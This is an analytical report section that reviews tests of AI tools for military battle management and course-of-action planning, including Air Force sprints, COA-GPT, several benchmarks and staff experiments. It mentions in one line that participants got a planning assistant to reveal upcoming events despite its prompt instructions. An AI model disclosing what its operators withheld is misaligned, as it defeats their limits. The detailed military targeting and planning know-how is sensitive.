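In April 2025 the US Air Force gave programmers from four companies and one military unit two weeks to write software for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. It called the event the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), and by the summer of 2026 it had held five. The DASH tools work during the battle, as RAID did, and each plan covers a single target or emergency rather than a campaign.

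### Fifty-two decisions

The sprints are based on the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, a description of decisions rather than a program, which Colonel Jonathan Zall began developing in 2022. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, the model divides command into 52 "subfunctions", each consisting of one choice and the information needed to make it. Thirteen concern battle management, and the sprints have so far dealt with three.

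Suppose a satellite spots an enemy missile launcher on an island.

1. "Perceive actionable entity" asks which actions are possible, permissible and desirable. Aircraft could bomb the launcher, jam its radar or keep watching it, but the rules of engagement may forbid bombing because there is a village nearby.
2. "Match effectors" ranks the means of carrying out each action. An aircraft, a ship and a cyber unit might all be able to interfere with the radar.
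3. "Generate battle courses of action" adds whatever the chosen means needs, such as a tanker, an escort, a route and a timetable.

Zall wanted to find out which of these tasks suit machines and which need people. In Brown's *Air Force plans to add 'science' to the 'art' of war*, Zall complained that calling battle management an art "end[s] up stopping a conversation" to which science could contribute. The breakdown makes each task small enough to program in two weeks and to measure, but earlier and later decisions depend on each other. Jamming may look desirable at the first step and much less so at the third, when it turns out to need the only tanker in the area.

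### DASH 1: seven times faster

A sprint begins with battle managers fighting a simulated battle using the tools they have at their home stations. This gives the Air Force a baseline and lets the programmers watch. The programmers then write software and test it in further simulations, as DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes. Meanwhile, the battle managers explain codenames, chat messages and crew roles. The companies can work beside real users, much as Texas Instruments did at Pearl Harbor. Because the scenarios are unclassified, they don't have to wait for clearances.

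DASH 1 tested the first function with American and Canadian battle managers. Breaking Defense wrote that the options included "anything from striking a hostile force to resupplying a friendly one". Henley (2025), an Air Force public affairs writer, reported in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that, in the initial results, people using the tools made decisions seven times faster on average than people without them. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with an error rate "on par" with theirs.

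Most of the extra solutions therefore came from covering more problems. The number of valid solutions per problem rose by less than half. The wider coverage is still useful if an unaided crew would have left the additional problems unanswered.

The baseline always came first, and the later scenarios were similar to it. By the final runs the battle managers had practised the task and spent days discussing it with programmers, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. RAID's organisers dealt with this by varying the order of their paired games. Practice alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold increase in speed, but its contribution is hard to estimate without the original times.

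### DASH 2: ten plans in eight seconds

In July 2025 six companies and a military team wrote tools for matching effectors to tasks. Journalists watched part of the event for DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. For each new task, the software ranked the available weapons by suitability, often with reasons. The options could include Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber units. Senior Airman Besner Carranza said ranking them by hand took about ten minutes.

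The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds, generated 30 times more options than people working alone, and were on par with people in accuracy. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

Other figures from the same sprint are hard to reconcile with these. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the sprints, told reporters that people had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software had produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software was 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, put the gain at sixteen-fold. At Claude's rate, a crew would produce about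 11 options in an hour. Thirty times that is roughly 340, far fewer than 6,000.

The figures may describe different tools, or one may be an average and another a single striking case. The software was certainly much faster, but the ratios vary too much for anyone to work out from them how many battle managers a headquarters still needs.

### Infrared weapons in cloudy weather

Claude added that some of the software's plans would not have worked. His example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that assigned an infrared-guided weapon to a target under cloud, where the sensor may not detect it. Such a mistake is more dangerous than an absurd one because the plan looks sensible to anyone who does not check the forecast.

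Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosts the sprints, attributed some inaccurate decisions to the Air Force's failure to give the software any weather data. Software uses only the information its designers have included, whereas a battle manager thinks about the weather without being told to. The tools also sometimes failed to recognise a particular message. Claude blamed the short schedule, which left no time for "checks and balances", and expected developers of a real system to take longer.

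Ohlund said that a single change to one company's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. The higher figure is a projection, not a test result, but if it is right, one fault caused at least two-thirds of the tool's invalid recommendations. This is encouraging because one fault is easier to fix than dozens of unrelated ones.

It also shows why the same error rate can mean different things for people and software. If each recommendation independently had a 30% chance of being invalid, all of the top three would be invalid less than 3% of the time (0.3³ = 0.027). But a program that ignores cloud may put three infrared weapons at the top of its list whenever the sky is overcast. A longer list doesn't protect against a fault that all the options share, and a battle manager may even be reassured because the options agree.

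### DASH 3: 97% against 48%

DASH 3, in September 2025, moved on to generating courses of action. Six companies and a military team took part, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. The problems included standard ones, such as planning an airstrike or diverting aircraft from a damaged base, and nonstandard ones, such as protecting a Navy ship that had broken down and was drifting.

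Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes, and that 48% of their courses of action were "viable and tactically valid". The tools were up to 90% faster, and the best of them reached 97% on the same measure. This was a much stronger result than in the first two sprints, when the software only matched people's accuracy.

The comparison is between the best tool and typical people. Henley gives neither the average for all seven tools nor the score of the best crew. Picking the best tool after seeing the results exaggerates how good it is. If seven equally good tools each had an 80% chance of getting any plan right, and each produced 20 plans, the luckiest would score about 91% on average. Such luck could not explain a lead of 49 percentage points, but the Air Force should expect less than 97% from a tool it has to choose in advance.

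The organisers also made the problems deliberately hard for the human operators. Ohlund told Breaking Defense, in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, that they had taken the operators "outside of their comfort zone". Most operators had trained for air operations, but they had only an hour to solve problems that also involved ships, satellites and jamming. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers also replaced the classified data that operators normally use with unclassified approximations.

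The scenario was new to both the people and the software. Both received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including the commander's intent and spreadsheets of each weapon's chance of defeating each target. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing, but Ohlund said the computer does not forget.

But the company behind the 97% had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages for its tool. The 19 minutes and the tools' times both leave out preparation, as the CADET comparison left out the work of entering the sketch. If two programmers each spent ten hours on the briefing and the tool then saved 18 minutes per plan, it would have to produce 67 plans to save as much time as they had spent. Preparing a table of missile ranges would soon save more time than it took, because the table can serve for months, but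 commanders write a new intent for each operation.

DASH 3 is therefore good evidence that a well-prepared tool can beat people who have to learn an unfamiliar problem from a thick briefing. This situation is realistic because a large war would probably require battle managers to use other services' weapons. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH 2, admitted lacking the training to do that fully. The results are much weaker evidence about routine air operations, or about how the tool would compare with an experienced staff drawn from all the services.

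### Who decided what was viable?

The Air Force evaluated the courses of action, but neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports who the assessors were, what standard they applied or whether they knew which plans came from software. CADET's developers had disguised the source of each plan, and their results suggested that tidiness alone could affect the grades. Presentation could also have affected the DASH assessments. For example, a hurried crew might leave out a tanker that every colleague would take for granted, and an assessor could mark the plan as incomplete while passing a fuller one from a computer.

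The number of plans is also not reported. If the people produced 25 plans and 12 were valid, the 95% confidence interval for the share of valid plans would run from about 28% to 68%. Even the top of that range is far below 97%, so a biased assessment would be a bigger concern than a small sample.

DASH 3 did not fully test the weakness that Claude had described either. The simulation could not model weather properly, so organisers announced its effects themselves, for example by closing an airfield. A tool that did not check for cloud could therefore still have scored well. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (facts invented by a language model), but a plan can still omit an important fact even if everything in it is true.

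### Tools alone and people with tools

The Air Force intends battle managers to work with these tools, so the most useful result would be how well they perform together. The organisers designed DASH 1 and DASH 2 to compare people alone with people using software, but most of the published figures describe the software's own output.

| Round | People alone | Tools alone | People with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
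| DASH 1 | Baseline times not given | Three times as many valid solutions, similar error rate | Decisions seven times faster |
| DASH 2 | Three plans in 16 minutes | Ten plans in eight seconds, similar error rate | Operators' impressions only |
| DASH 3 | 48% valid, about 19 minutes | Best tool 97% valid | Operators' impressions only |

Those impressions were favourable. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen arrived at DASH 3 sceptical of the software but came to trust it more, describing some of its outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Using the outputs as drafts is sensible, but a person's edits can make a plan worse as well as better.

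The operators are also supposed to catch the software's mistakes. If only 48% of their own plans for these problems were valid, they may not recognise an invalid one from a machine. But spotting a bad plan is usually easier than writing a good one, so the 48% does not show how well they would catch errors. The organisers could test this by putting faulty plans among the tool's recommendations and counting how many the operators reject, much as the Weasel experiment used a deliberately incomplete list.

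### Three tools in a chain

In May 2026 the Air Force connected the three functions in a larger sprint called MASH, adding "Multi-" to the front of the name. One company's tool recommended actions, a second's matched weapons to them, and a third's turned the result into courses of action. The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote the software that passed data between the tools, and operators saw the same screen whichever companies' tools were running. Space Force members joined the crews for the first time.

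In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Captain Adam Sochia said that one task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the software it could do five or six in that time. The team had also had a week's practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that analysis of the data was still under way but early trends resembled the previous results.

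Accuracy matters more when the tools are chained. If three tools are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors that nobody corrects, the whole chain is right 73% of the time. A chain of all 13 battle management functions would be right 25% of the time, or 67% if each function were right 97% of the time. People could check the output after every step, but that would use up much of the time saved. The Air Force therefore has to decide which steps people should check, and it cannot learn this by testing one function at a time.

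In July 2026, a Space Force officer led the crew in a further DASH. The teams built tools to "automate target action recommendations and generate rapid courses of action", according to a U.S. Air Force photo caption. The organisers changed the rules of engagement during the simulation and measured runs in real time, with and without the companies' tools. Elizabeth Frost, who led the laboratory's part, concluded that a well-designed team of people and machines can free an operator's mental resources. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for workload, speed or accuracy, so this round adds little to the evidence from 2025.

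Ohlund said that the July sprint had focused on game theory and that future sprints would too, with ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to real command but harder to score. Assessors can determine whether a missile has the range to reach its target, but they may reasonably disagree about whether to risk a tanker to save a drifting ship.

### Two meanings of "on the loop"

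Air Force officers consistently say that a person will make the final decision. Claude expects to need a human in the loop "for the foreseeable future", and Finney says the final decision-maker will always be human.

Ohlund, however, uses the terms unusually. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, a person in the loop helps to create the decision, while a person on the loop lets the computer make, sort and sequence all the recommendations and then makes "some final decisions". Under the usual definitions, both people are in the loop because nothing happens until they approve it. Moving from in the loop to on the loop, as Ohlund describes it, gives the computer more of the work but leaves formal authority with the person.

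Ohlund did not say that aircraft will attack unless an officer intervenes, though someone who hears that the Air Force is moving people "on the loop" may think so. But the promise that a human will always decide is less reassuring if that human now only chooses from a computer's list.

Major General Luke Cropsey, who was in charge of buying the Air Force's command systems, suggested keeping each use of AI narrow. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he argued that people would then still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like. A battle manager can see that an infrared weapon will fail in cloud, but would find it much harder to see why a chain of three tools chose a cyber attack over a bomb.

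These tools are most valuable where people's intuition is weakest, which is also where people are poorly placed to judge the tools' suggestions. Battle managers need much more help to think of using a satellite or a cyber unit than a fighter. They also lack the authority to order a space or cyber attack. Ohlund expects them to prepare a "menu of decisions" for a commander who has it. That commander could ask specialists to check the option if there is time.

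### Three hundred options for each problem

The software produced 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, or 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to review those for one problem and nearly 17 hours to review them all. Finney has noted that the number of available decisions is "great" and that they arrive faster and faster.

The tools in DASH 2 ranked their recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation. The ranking matters more than the number of options, because nobody will read 300 of them. If a battle manager looks only at the top three, the ranking has filtered out the other 99%. The software is then much closer to suggesting one option than to offering a full set of alternatives, even though it formally does the latter.

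Many of the 300 may also be nearly identical. Five aircraft, six weapons and ten attack times make 300 combinations, all for bombing the same launcher. FOX-GA's developers had to guard against such near-duplicates in the 1990s. Counting every option rewards a company for producing more variants. A count of workable plans that differ in some important respect would be more useful to the person choosing.

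A large set of courses of action can still be valuable if the computer keeps it in reserve, because the battle manager can then benefit from all 300 without reading them. Ohlund argues for generating many because only some will be carried out and the rest remain available as the situation develops. If a tanker turns back, for example, the software can remove every plan that relied on its fuel and show the best of those left.

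People can also benefit from a single option they would have missed. Mucheberger said that when something needed investigating, the RC-135 surveillance aircraft came to mind automatically, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. The satellite option is useful only if it appears near the top of the list, above dozens of ways to send the RC-135.

The software's choice of options depends on how it weighs the crew's safety against, say, the quality of the pictures. In DASH 3 the briefing included the commander's intent, and the most successful company's programmers had translated the briefing's written passages for their tool. If a tool ranks its options by such a translation, the programmers help decide which options the battle manager sees, so the commander should check their version of the intent before the fighting starts.

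## COA-GPT and tests of language models as military planners

A language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more text. It can take a commander's written intent as input without programmers translating it first, as they did in DASH 3. Its training also covers some tactics, so nobody has to write a rule for seizing a bridge. In February 2024, two researchers at the Army Research Laboratory published COA-GPT, which uses a language model to write whole COAs.

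### What goes into the prompt

Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, did not train a model of their own. They used GPT-4 Turbo from OpenAI, and a related model that could also interpret images. Everything specific to the battle went into the prompt, the text that a model receives before it answers:

- the mission, which was to cross a river by several bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side
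- the coordinates of the four bridges
- the type, position and identification number of every unit on both sides
- extracts from Army doctrine
- the two commands the model could give a unit, which were to move to a point and fight anything on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit
- a template for the answer, with a name for the plan, an explanation of why it would work, and one command for every friendly unit

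The short extracts from doctrine listed six forms of manoeuvre, four offensive tasks and three defensive ones but did not explain how to carry them out, so most of the model's information about tactics must have come from its training.

The model produces COAs within seconds. Software draws each one as arrows on a map. The commander picks one, types a comment and gets a new version. In the published example, the first comment told COA-GPT to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second told it to send only the scouts to the northern bridge, and to split the other ground units into two groups and send them toward the enemy's artillery. The revised plans followed both comments.

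COA-GPT's first draft was plan generation, because the model devised the scheme itself. By the end, a person had supplied most of the scheme, and the model was doing something closer to plan elaboration.

### The 2024 evaluation

Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. Sixteen friendly units, mostly tanks, attacked 17 enemy units, mostly mechanised infantry. The attackers gained ten points for each of their units that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit they destroyed. They lost ten for each of their units that was destroyed or went back over a bridge. If 14 units crossed and the attackers destroyed 12 enemy units but lost eight, they would score 140 + 120 − 80 = 180. The score did not change when each side lost one unit, and it included no points for taking the objective.

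The test compared COA-GPT with programs that had learned this battle by trial and error, and with a human expert who played it 15 times. One of the programs had started from a human demonstration and then practised in 112,000 simulated battles, whereas COA-GPT had no practice. Working from text alone and without any comments, COA-GPT still scored higher on average than every trained program. The version with images matched them at first and overtook them after one comment. The best version of COA-GPT came within 3.4% of the human expert's average.

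This was a striking result for models from 2023, but it is weaker evidence of planning ability than it seems, because the expert played the battle with a mouse and keyboard and could give new orders throughout. COA-GPT gave each unit only one command, at the start. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this is why it lost more friendly units than the other methods. A fairer test of planning would have asked an officer to write one command for each unit and give no further orders.

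The sample was also small. Each version of COA-GPT produced five COAs, and each COA ran ten times, for a total of 50 battles. Because the game is mostly deterministic, repeating a plan added little information, so each version's averages were effectively based on five plans.

The comments were the same two prewritten sentences every time. The higher scores afterwards show that the model follows instructions and that these instructions were good, but a commander in a hurry might not think of them.

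The plans were very simple. A COA-GPT plan had 16 untimed actions, whereas CADET's matrices had up to 500 timed ones. Neither of COA-GPT's two commands can make a unit wait, so it could not have held the engineers back until the smoke was in place. The enemy's behaviour was simple too, with ground units holding fixed positions at the crossings and aircraft flying a fixed patrol.

### COA-GPT at Fort Irwin

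In July 2026 the Army took COA-GPT to Fort Irwin for Project Convergence Capstone 6. Thousands of troops tried out more than 90 technologies at the exercise, according to Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026).

The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes an experiment that was more about communication than tactics. Amar Marathe, who manages COA-GPT, considers it a major scientific hurdle to convey intent clearly to machines when the people and systems are in different places. The experiment therefore let leaders at several levels of command draw on a shared map, using an interface from the company Hyssos Tech. The system had also become a test bed in which researchers could replace one component, such as the AI, without rebuilding the rest.

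The Army published its account on 24 July, five days before the exercise ended. The account gives no planning times, assessment of the plans or number of participants, and it does not name the language model. The trial therefore does not yet add to the evidence on feasibility. The trial does show that the Army still thought the idea worth pursuing after more than four years of joint work by the laboratory and the Army's command-and-control specialists.

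The Army hopes to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. A model can write a draft in seconds, but officers still have to understand the draft and decide whether to trust it. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page, advertises a much smaller gain, a 36% cut in planning time, and cites Thunderforge, a Pentagon project at the American commands for the Pacific and Europe.

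### MA-Bench and the step before the plan

COA-GPT received a clear mission and a complete list of the enemy's units. A real staff has to work these out from a pile of documents, in the step the Army calls mission analysis. The companies Scale AI and Data Machines published a test of this step in October 2026.

For *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), planning experts invented ten crises, each with 10 to 12 documents such as orders, intelligence summaries and legal annexes. Some reports are unconfirmed and some figures conflict. In one crisis, the United States is protecting Cuban civilians without a United Nations mandate while its staffs prepare plans for regime change that nobody has yet approved. The model has to write a brief of at most 3,000 words that sets out the tasks, limits, facts, assumptions and risks, and the information the commander will need.

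The experts also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items. Some test for a fact from a single document, such as the no-fly zone over the Cuban coast. Others require the model to combine several documents or infer something that no document states. For example, a good brief explains why the protection of civilians must stay separate from the plans for regime change.

A required finding earns 9, 5 or 2 points, and a specific mistake, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact, loses 5 or 9. Suppose a crisis had three required findings, worth 9, 5 and 2 points, and one possible mistake that deducts 9. A brief with the first two findings and no mistake would score 14 ÷ 16, or 0.875, while one with all three findings and the mistake would score 7 ÷ 16, or 0.44.

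Another language model, GPT-5.6, graded the briefs. To check its grading, four trained planners graded a sample of 190 items. GPT-5.6 agreed with the majority of planners on 78% of the items where they had a majority. Its agreement with the planners was moderate, about the same as their agreement with each other. Agreement was lower on whether a brief contained a serious mistake, so the counts of serious mistakes are less certain than the other results.

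The table gives the top five of the 20 models and three others.

| Model | Weighted score | Items right | Mistakes per brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.574 | 62% | 3.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.540 | 58% | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.514 | 56% | 4.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.505 | 56% | 3.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.485 | 53% | 3.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.428 | 49% | 4.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.340 | 41% | 5.0 |
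| Gemma 4 31B | 0.302 | 38% | 4.5 |

With only ten crises, each score is uncertain by about 0.08 either way, so the order of models with similar scores means little. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked low mainly because its content filter cut off nine of its 50 briefs, including every brief on one crisis. Without those nine, it would have scored 0.510. A headquarters could hardly rely on a model whose filter might cut off a brief mid-sentence when the subject is dangerous.

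No humans took the same test. The four planners only graded briefs, because a planning team needs a week or more to write one. It is therefore unknown whether a human staff would score above or below 62%. That score may not be bad, because a 3,000-word brief has room for only about 27 words on each of the 110 findings required in the average crisis, and a human staff would probably miss some too.

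### What the briefs left out

The models found 58% of the required points stated in a single document, 49% of those they had to piece together from several, and 33% of those they had to infer. They did best on the limits that higher headquarters had set (72%) and worst on identifying the information the commander would need for later decisions (31%) and the points at which those decisions would arise (38%). In the attack on the bridge, a model might correctly list the 1800 deadline but omit the need to watch the enemy reserve, whose movements could force the commander to change the plan.

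About 60% of the failures on required findings were plain omissions, and fewer than 2% were wrong or unsupported statements. In the Cuban crisis, one document named seven governments that had offered help. A brief by Claude Opus 5 cited the passage three times but referred only to "willing regional partners".

The word limit caused some of this. Without it, GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 0.078. Giving models more time to reason did not reliably help.

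Omissions are hard to catch when a machine drafts and an officer checks. An officer who compares every sentence with the documents will find most sentences correct, but will notice a gap only by knowing what should be there. In the Weasel experiment, several people who had seen an incomplete list of enemy plans also left out the plans missing from it.

### An enemy who replies

A plan can look excellent against an enemy who does nothing new. Suppose the brigade attacking the bridge has three plans, and the enemy's reserve company can either stay in the north or move south and mine the forest track. The table gives invented chances of success.

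| Brigade's plan | Reserve stays north | Reserve moves south | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest route | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| Forest route, with engineers and artillery ready | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Assault on the ridge | 65% | 75% | 65% |

A simulation that leaves the reserve in the north will rate the plain forest route highest. An enemy who expects this will move the reserve south, cutting the chance of success from 90% to 40%. If the staff judges each plan by its worst case, it will choose the forest route with engineers and artillery ready. The commander can do slightly better by being unpredictable and tossing a coin between that plan and the assault on the ridge. The chance of success is then 72.5% wherever the reserve is, since (80 + 65) ÷ 2 and (70 + 75) ÷ 2 both equal 72.5.

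Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, measured this effect in 50 invented scenarios. With its plan fixed, Blue won 92% of the time when Red drew one plan at random and 82% when Red drew eight and used the best. Vidra and colleagues then had five specialised programs propose plans for Blue, tested each plan against Red's replies, and repaired the two most promising. Blue's plans scored better on paper, but its win rate was still 82%.

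The experiment understates the problem because it scores each side's plan separately and then compares the scores. Red's best plan is therefore a good plan in general, not one that exploits a weakness in Blue's. Drawing eight plans instead of one was bound to help Red. Vidra and colleagues used simple programs that choose at random, not a language model.

*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models against an enemy that reacts. In its simulation, bombers and fighters attack a defended target. The defence uses a small language model, trained on earlier simulated battles, to predict where the attackers will go, and moves and fires accordingly. The attackers must follow their original plan to the end.

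Plans by Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 49% of the battles, plans by GLM-5 in 13%, and plans by Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 3%. Huang and colleagues' own system reached 61% by dividing up the work. One part looked for routes, a second estimated the losses and time on each, and a third wrote the orders. A set of fixed rules then checked the orders and sent them back if, for example, they had an aircraft firing more missiles than it carried. Such checks may therefore explain much of the gap between a poor planner and a good one, and the rule-based programs of the 1990s already did them well.

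The plans' success depended heavily on the opponent. In the easier setting, Qwen3-Max-Thinking's plans succeeded 4% of the time against the predicting defence and 7% against a much simpler one. They succeeded 67% of the time against a defence run by GLM-5, although that figure seems to come from very few battles. A staff that lets a general-purpose language model play the enemy may therefore become too confident in its plan.

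### What other countries have published

Huang and colleagues work at Zhengzhou University, so their paper shows that Chinese academics are openly studying machine-written plans, but it is not evidence of what the Chinese armed forces use.

Park, Shim and Kim (2026) surveyed the field in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*. Two of them work for South Korea's defence ministry and its research agency. They report that several countries are building systems to generate COAs, but that secrecy makes it hard to tell how advanced the systems are. The recent military systems they name, COA-GPT and the Maven Smart System, are both American.

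Their own design, which they have not yet tested, assigns a different kind of software to each step. A language model would extract the tasks from the higher headquarters' order. Fixed rules would describe the ground, and another model would guess the positions of hidden enemy units from the enemy's doctrine and the terrain. A simulation would then compare the possible courses of action, and the commander would choose.

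Other evidence suggests two weaknesses in this design. Park and colleagues say that mission analysis needs more precision than any other step, yet they give much of it to the kind of model that missed at least 38% of the items in MA-Bench. They would also test each COA against the enemy's most likely action. In the bridge example, this could lead the staff to choose the plan that has the worst outcome if the enemy does something else.

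Public research in NATO is at an earlier stage. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) describes a NATO research group that follows commercial models and looks for military uses for them.

### Which steps are within a model's reach

The evidence differs from step to step, and most of it concerns models that companies replace within months.

| Planning step | Latest test and models | What the models could do |
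|---|---|---|
| Mission analysis | MA-Bench, October 2026: 20 models, including Muse Spark 1.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra | Draft a brief that is mostly accurate but has large gaps |
| Developing a COA | COA-GPT, February 2024: GPT-4 Turbo. Huang and colleagues, May 2026: Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and others | Write plans that a simulator can run and that often succeed in small battles |
| Wargaming | Huang and colleagues, May 2026: GLM-5 as the enemy | Play the enemy, apparently poorly without special training |
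| Comparing COAs, approving one, writing the order | None of these tests | Unknown |

Language models can clearly produce a first draft of a COA, and the Air Force's results for short plans support this. A model can also list the tasks and limits in a long order, and an officer can check that list quickly. The evidence does not yet support letting a model decide what the commander will need to know, or certify that its own plan will survive an intelligent enemy. No one has repeated CADET's blind comparison using brigade plans written by a language model.

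All these steps become harder if a headquarters loses its connection and has to use a small model on its own computers. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 tactical situations from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The small models broke the law of war in close to 70% of the cases that tested it, while the best commercial models mostly complied. Withholding information or compressing a model to fit a smaller computer also made decisions much worse. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering reduced the violations.

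Larger models are improving quickly. On MA-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.370, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.460 and GPT-6 Astra 0.485, and the number of mistakes per brief fell from 4.6 to 3.1.

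## Staff officers planning with language models

MA-Bench and the simulated battles measured what language models produce by themselves. On a staff, officers decide when to consult a model, what to ask it and how much of its answer to keep. Whether a model helps or harms planning therefore depends on how they use it as well as on the quality of its answers.

### The Marine Corps college

The Marine Corps Command and Staff College ran five planning exercises in the 2024–2025 academic year. In four of them, it gave a few students a tool for using language models. The students were officers working in planning teams that combined operations, intelligence, logistics and other specialities. In *Human-Machine Planning*, Chapa and Cantu (2025) describe how the students used the tool. One of the two taught at the college, and the other had just been a student there.

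The evidence consists of surveys of students about their own experience and the vendor's records of how much they used the tool. It includes no control group, planning times or grades for the plans. The results therefore show when officers turn to a model, but not whether their plans improve.

Students used the tool most in mission analysis, at the start of planning. Chapa and Cantu think this is because a team is trying to widen its range of ideas at that stage and has to narrow them down later. Use fell in the later steps, but the students who kept going reported better answers. Chapa and Cantu suggest that persistence led to the better answers. It is also possible that nobody improved and that the dissatisfied students stopped using the tool. If five students rate the model's answers at 4 out of 10 and five rate them at 8, the average rises from 6 to 8 when the five dissatisfied students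 give up.

Officers were also keener on the model when working outside their own field. An Army artillery officer was much more eager to use it when assigned to plan supply or information operations, because the officer expected it to be better at the basics of an unfamiliar subject than at the details of gunnery. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own specialities and often found that the model only repeated what they already knew.

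Officers who consult a language model mainly on subjects outside their specialty, which is a sensible way to use a reference book, rely on it most where they are least able to check it. An artillery officer would notice if a plan put the guns out of range, but might miss a fuel estimate that left out the return journey.

The model played only a minor part in the work for two other reasons. Most students had little experience with such tools and struggled to get anything useful from them, so their enthusiasm soon turned to frustration. When they had questions, they also usually asked each other rather than the model.

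Chapa and Cantu conclude that the planning team has to change. The existing team dates from before language models, and its members can already settle questions quickly by talking, so they have less reason to use an optional tool. They recommend that team leaders write prompts in advance, train a few members well enough to coach the rest, and set points at which the team must compare its work with the model's, such as the initial mission analysis, the comparison of courses of action and the risk assessment.

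The training is easy to defend, but the compulsory checkpoints are harder to justify on this evidence. Officers may have asked their colleagues simply because their colleagues gave better answers. The college could test whether the checkpoints improve plans by requiring them for half its teams and having instructors grade all the plans without knowing which teams had them.

### The CAE and Dstl experiment

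Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, and the simulation company CAE ran a more controlled experiment, described in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025). Participants had to protect an industrial site beside a waterway from intruders, attacks and accidents, using a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. Most threats called for the same response, which was to send something to investigate and then send whatever could deal with the threat.

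The assistant used three language models from OpenAI. One took about two minutes to write an overall plan before the start. A second read the log of events and suggested the next step within about ten seconds. The third answered questions, such as what to do if no guard was available. Participants could ignore the plan, the suggestions and the answers.

The ten participants worked for CAE's British defence business, and none reported any military experience. Each did the task four times, with and without the assistant for both five threats that came one at a time and 14 that could overlap. Price and colleagues varied the order to account for improvement with practice, which the Air Force did not do in its DASH sprints. An eye tracker recorded where participants looked.

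| Average result | 5 threats, alone | 5 threats, assistant | 14 threats, alone | 14 threats, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 84% | 67% |
| Threats resolved | 80% | 76% | 42% | 41% |
| Seconds before investigation | 41 | 48 | 73 | 73 |
| Further seconds to resolve | 69 | 90 | 64 | 51 |
| Workload (out of 100) | 39 | 51 | 66 | 71 |
| Trust in the assistant (out of 100) | – | 70 | – | 53 |

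The assistant produced no measurable benefit. When there were 14 threats, people investigated about nine with the assistant and nearly 12 without it, the only statistically significant difference in performance. They also felt more rushed with the assistant. The rise in overall workload could be due to chance.

The eye-tracking data suggest a reason. People spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant and looked at the simulation about a quarter less than before, yet they asked the assistant only about one real question per run. Its suggestions appeared as dense text in a separate window, so people had to look away from the site to read them. RAID had avoided this problem by drawing its forecasts on the commander's map.

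The advice was mostly credible, although the researchers judged this by reading the logs and did not score its accuracy. Some of it was false. For example, the assistant confirmed that further armed units were available when there was only one. The first model had also received the list of threats in advance, an advantage no real assistant would have. Some participants got the assistant to reveal what would happen next, despite instructions in its prompt not to.

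The experiment had only ten participants, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Judging by the spread of the results, it could have missed a change of ten percentage points in either direction in the share of threats resolved. The task may also have been too simple for advice to matter, and the assistant could not recommend the nearest unit because it had no information on where the units were. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, but a better model would not by itself reduce the amount of reading.

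The experiment provides little evidence about a staff with several hours to plan, because that staff has time to read a page of advice and argue about it. It is more relevant to battle managers and to the bridge attack once the attack has started. Trust in the assistant fell when the work became hectic, which is when its designers would most like people to use it.

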